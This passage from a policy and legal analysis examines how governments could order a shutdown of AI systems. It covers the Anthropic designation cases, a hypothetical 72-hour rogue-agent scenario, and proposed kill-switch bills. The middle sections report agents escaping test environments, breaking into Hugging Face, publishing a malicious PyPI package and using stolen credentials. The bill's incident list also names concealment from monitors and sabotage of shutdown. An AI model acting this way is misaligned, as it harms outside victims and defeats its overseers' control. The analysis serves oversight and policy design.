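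Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the company challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 before a federal judge in California. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

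In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the President's directive, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In the department's four-page risk memo, written after Hegseth had announced the outcome, its author complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the formal designation, the same author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

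Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The memo warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot reach its models once they are running on military systems. A short exchange of letters could have corrected this mistake, and the government later stopped relying on the claim. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

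On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The D.C. Circuit (2026) accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable financial harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

According to CCIA, the majority held that a supply-chain risk does not require a bad motive and depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. The majority's reading could be useful against an AI system that malfunctions without anyone intending it, but the Act would only remove the system from government supply chains.

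The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 Act uses the weaker word "manipulate". The courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation.

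*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its supply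 chain under the 2018 Act.

### The European test

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects expression, and the European Court of Human Rights applies three tests to a cutoff that restricts it. The cutoff must be based on a law clear enough for people to foresee the law's effects (legality). It must meet a pressing need connected with a legitimate aim, such as public safety (necessity). It must not do more harm than that aim justifies (proportionality).

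The European Court of Human Rights has been strict about collateral blocking, in which a block aimed at one site also cuts off others. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on a page accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The telecoms authority said it could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, which hosted the page. A doctoral student lost access to his academic site and complained to the European court. In *Yildirim v. Turkey* (2012), it ruled for the student because Turkish law did not clearly allow a block on a whole platform and the Turkish judges had not looked for a narrower solution.

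In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), officials had blocked the IP address of a site with cannabis-themed folk tales, which also blocked Kharitonov's site about electronic publishing because it shared that address. The court found a violation because Russian law let officials block an address without checking whether innocent sites shared it, and gave the owners of those sites too little protection.

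Cutting power to a shared data centre could raise the same problem on a much larger scale. A European government would need a law that clearly allowed it to cut off innocent tenants, and would have to explain why it couldn't disconnect only the dangerous machines. Saving lives would be a strong justification. A government can also formally set aside some Convention rights, including free expression, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

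### Review before and after

When a judge must approve a cutoff first, the government has to justify it before anyone loses service, but the judge may hear only the government's side, as with a seizure warrant. A court that reviews a cutoff afterwards can test both sides' evidence, but the service usually stays off until the court rules. To restore service sooner, a challenger in the United States generally has to pass much the same test as for a preliminary injunction.

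A measure may stay in force even if the company challenging it wins in court. Lin cites an August 2026 case in which the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had wrongly denied Hesai, a Chinese company, a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. The court sent the case back but left the label in place.

The table counts from the day each measure was announced or took effect.

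| Measure | Did a judge pause it? | Later ruling |
|---|---|---|
| US seizure of steel mills, 1952 | After 21 days, but higher courts suspended the ruling during the appeal | Unlawful, after 55 days |
| Google Sites block in Turkey, 2009 | No | Rights violation, after three and a half years |
| Block of Kharitonov's site, 2012 | No | Rights violation, after seven and a half years |
| EU ban on RT, 2022 | Refused after 28 days | Lawful, after nearly five months |
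| US sanctions on Tornado Cash, 2022 | No | Unlawful, after just over two years |
| Anthropic: the measures challenged in California, 2026 | After 27 days | Mostly unlawful, after six months |
| Anthropic: designation under the 2018 Act, 2026 | Refused after 36 days | Lawful, after nearly seven months |

Courts can move much faster. The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after the government first went to court, and a California judge stopped the WeChat ban before it took effect. But an AI emergency could be over before a judge had heard both sides, and few judges would order a system restarted while officials said it was still attacking hospitals. Later review would matter more if the order was a mistake and nobody had lifted it.

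### Do lawsuits deter officials?

The prospect of a lawsuit did not stop officials in most of these cases. Hegseth announced the result before assembling the file. Officials also face little personal risk. In 2025 an appeals court held that the NRA could not collect damages from Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to penalise AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers protected speech.

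Lawsuits have influenced how the government writes its bans. After courts blocked the 2020 TikTok orders, Congress passed a law that named the company and gave it a way to avoid the ban.

It is harder to know how often lawyers persuade officials not to act, because courts have no record of orders that were never issued. Presidents have been reluctant to sanction Americans since the Islamic charity cases, which suggests that legal risk deters some orders. In an AI emergency, officials would probably still act, but they might choose a narrower order or a law that fits the facts better.

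A provider can cause more delay by refusing to obey an order than by complying and then suing. In the San Bernardino case, Apple had not complied with the judge's order when the FBI dropped its request nearly six weeks later.

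## Where would existing powers fail against an AI that nobody controls?

A six-week delay was tolerable for a locked phone but would not be for an AI agent breaking into hospitals. The table scores the main ways to order or carry out a cutoff against an agent that no person is directing. A 2 means the power would probably work on that point, a 1 means it might, and a 0 means it would probably fail. A power scores higher on "Who decides" when fewer people have to agree, and higher on "Review" when someone independent can correct a mistake soon.

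| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Speed | Reach | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's suspension clause | 2: the provider | 2: reasonable belief in a security risk | 2: minutes | 1: one provider, worldwide | 0: mostly the provider itself |
| US restraining order | 1: a victim and a judge | 1: imminent harm and someone to sue | 1: a day after filing | 1: may not bind an innocent host | 2: a hearing within weeks |
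| US warrant | 1: an agent and a judge | 1: probable cause of a crime | 2: hours, with evidence ready | 1: mostly property in the US | 1: a judge, hearing one side |
| US sanctions | 1: the Treasury, under a presidential order | 1: a foreign threat and target | 1: same day once listed, but weeks to prepare | 2: most large providers | 1: courts, slowly |
| US export-control letter | 2: one Commerce bureau | 1: risk from foreign access | 2: under five hours | 1: the company it names | 1: courts, on narrow grounds |
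| US power over cables | 1: the president | 0: war or a threat of war | 1: untested on the internet | 1: US networks | 1: courts, afterwards |
| US grid orders | 1: the energy secretary | 0: a power shortage or an attack on the grid | 2: same day | 0: backup power takes over | 1: courts, afterwards |
| EU interim order on a model | 1: the Commission | 1: probable breach by a developer | 1: untested | 0: the EU market, not running copies | 1: courts, afterwards |
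| EU crisis mechanism | 0: the Commission and national regulators | 2: serious threat to public security | 1: about three days | 0: the largest platforms only | 1: courts, afterwards |
| UK network suspension | 2: a minister | 2: threat to public safety | 2: immediate | 1: networks in the UK | 1: objections afterwards |
| Australia's Part 3A | 1: one to three ministers | 2: serious harm to infrastructure | 2: hours | 1: Australian infrastructure | 0: a watchdog that cannot cancel orders |
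| Mutual legal assistance | 0: officials in two countries | 1: usually a crime in both | 0: often months | 1: cooperating countries | 2: a local judge |

A row's total would be misleading, because a single zero can make a power useless. The provider's clause scores best on every criterion except reach and review, but the clause itself doesn't oblige the provider to use it.

### A 72-hour case

Suppose an American developer has lost control of an AI agent, which is now breaking into hospital networks in Ohio and Bavaria. It runs on rented servers in Virginia, Frankfurt and a third country whose authorities ignore foreign requests. Each server holds its own copy of the model, so the developer can't stop the agent by closing an account. One shell company rents from all three hosts and pays by card and in a stablecoin, a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. At first the hospitals know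 only that someone is attacking them.

In the first six hours, the Ohio hospital can disconnect its own systems without any legal authority, which may protect patients sooner than anything officials do. Its security staff then trace some of the traffic to the Virginia host and call the host. Under its contract, the host can suspend the account if it reasonably decides the account is a security risk. The hospital's logs and the host's traffic records should be enough evidence for that decision.

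A willing host might act in less than an hour, judging by Netcraft's 33-minute median. If the traffic looked ambiguous, the host might investigate first, as Microsoft did for 41 days in the Unit 8200 case. The contract probably doesn't require the host to preserve the data on the machine, which investigators will need to identify the model.

The FBI can start investigating as soon as the hospital calls. Investigators can't yet rule out human hackers, so the FBI's legal position is about as good as it will ever be.

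If the Virginia host won't act voluntarily, the FBI could seek a warrant during the rest of the first day. An agent can swear to the facts by telephone, and a judge could sign the warrant within hours. The hospital could instead sue unknown defendants and seek a restraining order. Microsoft did this in Miami, and the judge granted the order the day after Microsoft filed. The warrant is the better choice here because, in a restraining order, the judge might only request an innocent host's help rather than require it.

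Neither document lets anyone enter a building in Frankfurt. German prosecutors can open their own case, because a Bavarian hospital is among the victims and can give them evidence directly. There is no good precedent for how long this would take, because Operation Endgame took years to prepare. One or two days seems plausible if the FBI already knows whom to call.

The card company and the stablecoin's issuer could probably block the shell company's payments under their own terms, but sanctions law doesn't require them to do so until the Treasury lists the company or its wallet addresses. The Treasury could use its existing cyber sanctions order, but only against a foreign person, and nobody has yet established where the shell company comes from. Even a quick listing wouldn't stop servers whose rent the agent had already paid. The Commerce Department can't send an export-control letter yet,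 because nobody knows whose model it is.

On the second day, the Virginia server is off and German police are about to reach the one in Frankfurt. The third host hasn't answered. A formal request for legal assistance would go to a government that ignores such requests, and the host has no business in the United States or Germany that a court could threaten.

The Treasury could sanction the host itself, which is clearly foreign. It would need evidence that the host met the criteria in the cyber order, and the host's refusal to act after a warning might help show this. American companies would have to drop the host the same day, and many foreign ones probably would too. If the host's network carriers were among them, the server could lose its connection. But the host's other customers would also lose service.

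Governments can also protect their own networks. If British hospitals were at risk, a UK minister could have British carriers restrict their service to keep the server out. Australia's minister could order Australian hospitals to disconnect affected systems. In peacetime, American officials could only ask carriers to block the server. EU regulators could vote on crisis measures within 48 hours of a request, but the measures wouldn't cover the three hosts because none of them is a very large platform.

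**On the third day**, the developer recognises its own model in the evidence and tells the FBI. Investigators also learn that the shell company is from Delaware, that its only director died last year, and that nobody is giving the agent instructions. These discoveries help the engineers but damage the government's legal position. The Treasury can no longer name a foreign owner, and prosecutors who want another warrant must explain what crime the property is connected with. Any restraining order stays in force for up to 14 days, but if investigators found a fourth server that afternoon, they would need a new warrant, with a weaker case for it.

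The developer can obey an order, but it doesn't control the copies of the agent. The Commerce Department could restrict the developer's foreign customers within hours, and the European Commission could try to keep the developer's models off the EU market. Both measures would cut off ordinary users without stopping the agent.

After 72 hours, the Virginia server is almost certainly off and the Frankfurt one probably is. The third is still running unless sanctions have worked. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that investigators have found every server and that the agent hasn't moved.

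### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest real event was legally much simpler than an AI that nobody controls would be, because the agents started on their developer's own machines. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them were involved in unauthorised cooperation.

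Hugging Face stopped the break-in itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' first action to 9 July and their last to 13 July, about four and a half days later, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face needed two days to stop the attack after detecting it.

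For a week after the attack ended, investigators didn't know whose AI system was responsible. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew only that the attacker was an AI system, not which model it was or whose. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were involved. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, when it found that they had held credentials that Hugging Face already knew were stolen.

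OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests. By 23 July it believed that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI controlled the machines and wanted to stop the models, but it still took ten days to find and shut down the last one. Finding every copy on other companies' machines would presumably be harder.

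The government knew about the attack but doesn't appear to have issued any orders. OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had been told of the attack, according to Reuters' sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The White House's science adviser received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. By then Hugging Face had been free of the agents for more than a week. The agents had also used four accounts on other services, and OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

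### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. It later found a fourth incident, from January.

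In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, which limited the damage but didn't stop the model. By then 15 systems had run the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data transfers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July, in 10 of its 122 test runs. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It didn't need any public power to do so because it was running the tests. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and it helped remove what they had left behind.

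| Incident | Who stopped it | How long it lasted | Public power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About four and a half days | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5's package | PyPI removed the package | About an hour online | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a company | Apparently nobody, and the test runs ended | Four runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each | None reported |
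| Anthropic's research model | The model stopped after recognising a real target | One run of similar length | None reported |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Apparently nobody, and the test run ended | One run of similar length | None reported |
| AISI's tests | AISI | Up to three days, including an hour after the alert | None reported |

These incidents are good evidence that private companies can often stop an agent before any official gets involved. They also show that noticing the problem can take much longer than stopping it. They provide little evidence about an agent running on a stranger's servers, because in each case somebody could end the test.

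### What the law is missing

None of the American or European powers in the table lists loss of control as a trigger. California's Senate Bill 53 mentions it, according to Apollo Research, but the term has no agreed definition, so such a trigger would be hard to apply. The British and Australian powers suggest that a shutdown law may not need such a trigger, since danger to the public is enough to invoke them. China's emergency plan includes AI security incidents, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI disasters on the scale of major natural disasters.

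Legislators could also tie stronger powers to formal warning levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five levels. At level 1, signs of loss of control appear only in research or controlled tests, while level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. OpenAI's agents were in a controlled test and inside another company's live systems at the same time, so officials could easily have argued about which level applied while the attack continued.

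The lack of a legal person to name in an order caused no trouble until the third day of the 72-hour case. It would matter more in a long emergency, when officials would have to renew old orders and obtain new ones.

A domestic threat is a more serious problem for the United States, because sanctions and export controls both depend on a foreign link. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the summer's incidents, are American. The US government could more easily act against a foreign company that lost control of the same agent.

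Hosts and payment firms mostly have no duty to act before they receive an order. The Virginia host could legally ignore the hospital's call, at least until the harm became obvious enough for someone to sue the host. Requiring these firms to keep an emergency contact, preserve evidence and respond within a few hours would probably save more time than a new presidential power, because officials could use the requirement on the first day.

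No single authority can bind every provider at once. The 72-hour case involved three hosts, two payment firms and several network carriers in at least three countries. Treasury sanctions come closest, but they require a suitable target.

Evidence would be in dispute for much longer than three days. Anthropic said in July that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. After more thorough tests, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that making it more obvious that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour. A judge can't be expected to settle overnight what an agent "intended" if the developer can misjudge its own model even with the full records. A trigger based on the agent's actions would be much easier to prove.

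Even collecting evidence may be difficult. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A hospital would probably not have such a model ready.

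No national law can solve the problem of AI copies running in an uncooperative country. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and argues that the second kind requires immediate investment in resilience, to reduce what an AI system can attack. For a hospital, this could mean being able to treat patients with its networks disconnected. That would help against the copies on all three servers, whatever the third country's government decided.

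### RAND's advice

Somani and colleagues described several of these problems for RAND in July 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. They found that detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and that companies had no consistent way to escalate a risk. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed. OpenAI's staff had to make such an escalation decision on 27 June, and they let the test continue.

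The RAND study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write clear escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Governments should consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and do more to track computing resources.

Mandatory reporting might have helped most in July. If OpenAI had been required to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May or June, the FBI would at least have had a company to call when Hugging Face reported an attack by unknown AI agents. Better tracking of computing would help investigators find the servers in Virginia and Frankfurt, but probably not the third one.

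The study's main recommendations don't include a new legal power to order a shutdown. Better preparation would make existing powers faster to use but would not widen them. In August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI asked for mandatory reporting with the ability to investigate, and for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

### Would officials simply act first?

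In an emergency, officials might act first and find a legal justification later. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is good evidence that they would. That order kept Fable offline for 18 days, even though *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls its legal basis unsettled. An improvised order would probably work on the Virginia host too, because few companies would keep a server running after the attorney general told them it was attacking hospitals.

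But Anthropic controlled every copy of its models and chose to obey. A German host has no reason to obey an American official who cites no law, and the third host ignores even formal requests. Legal authority also matters to companies that want to help. US sanctions law and Australia's Part 3A protect companies that comply in good faith. A company asked to act by telephone has only its contract to rely on, and its lawyers may want to review the contract before the company acts.

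Acting first also increases the risk of acting against the wrong target. Rasser argues that emergency authority without a credible evaluator leads to measures that aren't based on verified findings. He proposes a 72-hour review that would check a specific claim against tests the government had already run, which is more realistic than examining an unfamiliar model from scratch. The review would suit a dispute like the one over Fable, but it would be too slow if an agent were already attacking hospitals. Officials would then need to stop the server first and hold the review afterwards.

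In July, nobody in government appears to have acted first. Officials can't improvise a response to an attack whose source they don't know, and Hugging Face had already stopped OpenAI's agents by the time OpenAI identified them as its own. Rehearsals might help with the next attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council had to recommend a response to a "Robot Insurgency". Similar exercises could include the hosting companies and foreign prosecutors whom officials would need to call.

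The objection is strongest for an obvious catastrophe, when few people would insist on clear legal authority before acting, and much weaker for an agent that disrupts a few dozen hospitals while its developer disputes the evidence. Officials would still worry about being wrong, and companies about being sued, so an unclear law could keep them from acting on the first day.

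## Would the shutdown laws proposed in 2026 close the gaps?

Three sets of proposals in 2026 would have made the law clearer. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order an AI company to shut down a model. California's government published a plan for a similar state power. In Britain, parliamentarians asked for an emergency shutdown power, while the government added different powers over technology suppliers and AI developers to a cybersecurity bill. None of these proposals had become law by 5 December 2026.

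### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the federal bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated ten days earlier, so its wording may differ from the official version.

The bill covers a company only if it operates an AI system developed using computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. The company must also offer that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

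The largest AI developers almost certainly qualify. A laboratory that had built a very capable model but not yet sold access to any models would not qualify, because it would have had no revenue the year before. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario, which retrained somebody else's model for hacking, would not qualify either. If cloud prices halved, a developer could also use twice as much computing before reaching the $100 million threshold. Homeland Security could correct this, because it would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

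A covered company would have to be able to stop running its model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Because the company would already have these capabilities, courts would rarely face the question left open by the San Bernardino iPhone case, which is whether they can order a company to build a tool it doesn't have.

But the bill makes an exception for failures caused by a "technical defect", which do not count as violations if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception could let a company whose off switch failed in an emergency avoid a fine by repairing the switch weeks later.

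### What counts as an incident

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
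- Concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Three of the four kinds of incident don't require any harm. If a model hid its actions from its monitors, for example, Homeland Security could act before anyone got hurt. The second kind does require harm, which is a serious problem because the government would have to wait until something had gone wrong.

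The fourth kind may be too broad. A shopping chatbot that ignored its operator's instructions and started giving relationship advice might literally be pursuing an unintended goal. The bill deals with this mainly by requiring the order to be proportionate to the incident.

Under the bill, the government still could not act on a warning alone. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only when describing measures a company should be able to take, such as slowing a model down. If testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the model had not yet misbehaved, the secretary would have no power to stop it.

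### The two cases the sponsors cite

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), an announcement from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline, but the bill might not have covered either case.

All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking an AI system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. OpenAI was running hacking exercises when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test.

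Homeland Security could answer that the test did not extend beyond OpenAI's own systems, because nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped from it. I think this is the better reading, but OpenAI would still have a reasonable argument because the bill does not define "other structured testing".

The timing may explain the problem, since the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face stopped the break-in and a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The exclusion is probably meant to protect companies that provoke bad behaviour from AI systems in a laboratory so that they can fix it. Congress could keep that protection and add that an attack on an outsider's computers never counts as part of a test.

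The exclusion also weakens the bill's reporting rule, which requires companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. One of OpenAI's teams noticed unauthorised internet use in late May, so a report on it would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the break-in began. But if the agents' behaviour counted as part of a test, OpenAI would not have had to report it.

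The bill applies even less clearly to the Anthropic case. Officials feared that people would jailbreak Fable to get help with hacking, but then the person supplies the goal. The government did not claim that Fable had resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. Officials might argue that a jailbroken model has overridden its safety restrictions, but their example came from Amazon's researchers, who were arguably testing the model. In the same circumstances, Commerce would probably use export law again, and the bill would not prevent that.

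### The order and the appeal

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of Homeland Security. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order. No judge would have to approve it, and the company would have no right to a hearing first.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. The agency would then check its compliance, with an on-site inspection if necessary. The duty to preserve evidence improves on the cloud contracts, which leave preservation mostly to the provider. The secretary would also have to send Congress a report explaining the decision.

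The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. That court took nearly seven months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that had done nothing wrong could be offline for months. It also lets only the company appeal, not a hospital or software firm that depends on the model.

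A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Homeland Security would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, so fines would be too slow to force a company to act on the first day. The attorney general could act faster by suing and asking a judge for a restraining order.

### Would it reach a company that only rents out servers?

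The bill would probably cover only part of a big cloud company's business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer customers access to models such as Claude. If they earned enough from that access, Homeland Security could treat them as covered companies and order them to stop running a model.

A company that rents out plain servers does not operate the programs its customers install or offer those programs to anyone else, and it earns its money from the machines. The Virginia host in the 72-hour case would therefore almost certainly fall outside the bill. The developer in that case might be covered but had no control over the three copies, so all three servers could keep running even if the secretary sent the developer a lawful order.

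Congress could fix this by letting the secretary also send an order to anyone whose machines are running a dangerous model. Giving these hosts legal protection for obeying in good faith, as Australia does, would make sense. The bill does not give that protection even to AI developers.

H.R. 9917 does not appear to have advanced since July. The U.S. House of Representatives record identifies the version introduced on 23 July. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

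### California's plan

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered the work in September, and four outside experts advised on it, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

The state could order a shutdown when a threat was imminent, without waiting for an incident. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by the Lost Coast Outpost, reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. That limit is sensible as long as officials don't have to wait long for a company to refuse.

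Newsom's plan, which his supporters call a kill switch, would have several layers of intervention, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Developers would have to prepare verified plans for containing their models and show that they could shut them down. Internet and power companies would also have a role. The plan is closer to the Brown University ladder than the federal bill is, because it does not depend entirely on the developer.

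The plan would also cut the deadline for reporting most serious safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Companies would still have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. If this rule had covered what OpenAI's team saw in late May, the state would have known by early June, about five weeks before the break-in. Independent testing would apply during a model's training and development and after its release, so a company could not avoid oversight by not releasing a model.

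Those tests might give officials better evidence than they had against Fable in June. But Rif Saurous, of the AI evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs that work with them. The plan therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. The plan would also protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, which could help when a company has not told the state what its staff have seen.

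California could apply a shutdown law more widely than most states could because several of the largest AI companies are based there. It could order a company in San Francisco to shut down a model running in Texas, just as a court can order a local company to act elsewhere. It would have much more trouble giving orders to a power company in Virginia. Developers might also argue that one state was trying to regulate the whole country, and Congress could override California's law.

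The plan is still a set of recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, wants Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers sooner, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report's detailed guidance on shutdown powers. Legislators would still have to decide what counts as imminent and how much proof officials need.

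### Britain's cybersecurity bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing security rules to more of the companies that essential services depend on. Parliamentarians outside the government have tried to add a shutdown power. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed emergency powers to stop dangerous AI systems and to shut down data centres during a national security threat. He called the powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

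A power to shut down data centres would fill the gap left by section 132 of the Communications Act, which covers networks but probably not the computers connected to them. A power to stop particular machines would usually be better, because it would spare a data centre's other tenants.

The UK government has focused on suppliers. In August it proposed letting a senior minister order companies in critical sectors, including health, energy and data centres, to stop buying from a particular supplier. The minister could also make them disable or remove any of the supplier's products they already had. The minister would not have to tell the supplier and could forbid the companies to discuss the order (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*).

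A minister could probably use this power to make British hospitals stop using a dangerous AI model. The power would be harder to use against an agent running on a rented server, because whoever rented the server is the data centre's customer, not its supplier.

On 19 October the government proposed another clause, this one about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats. The government would set the details in later regulations, after consulting industry.

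Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise companies that did not cooperate. If a British energy company used a model, even one with published weights, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier under the bill. On either reading, the clause mainly gives the government a power to investigate, which might help officials understand a dangerous model but would not let them switch it off.

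The bill's reporting rules might help more in the first hours of an emergency. Data centres and certain technology companies would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that they would have to report some security breaches even if services were still running, and then warn affected customers. The National Cyber Security Centre would also receive the reports, so it might notice that one agent was behind several attacks.

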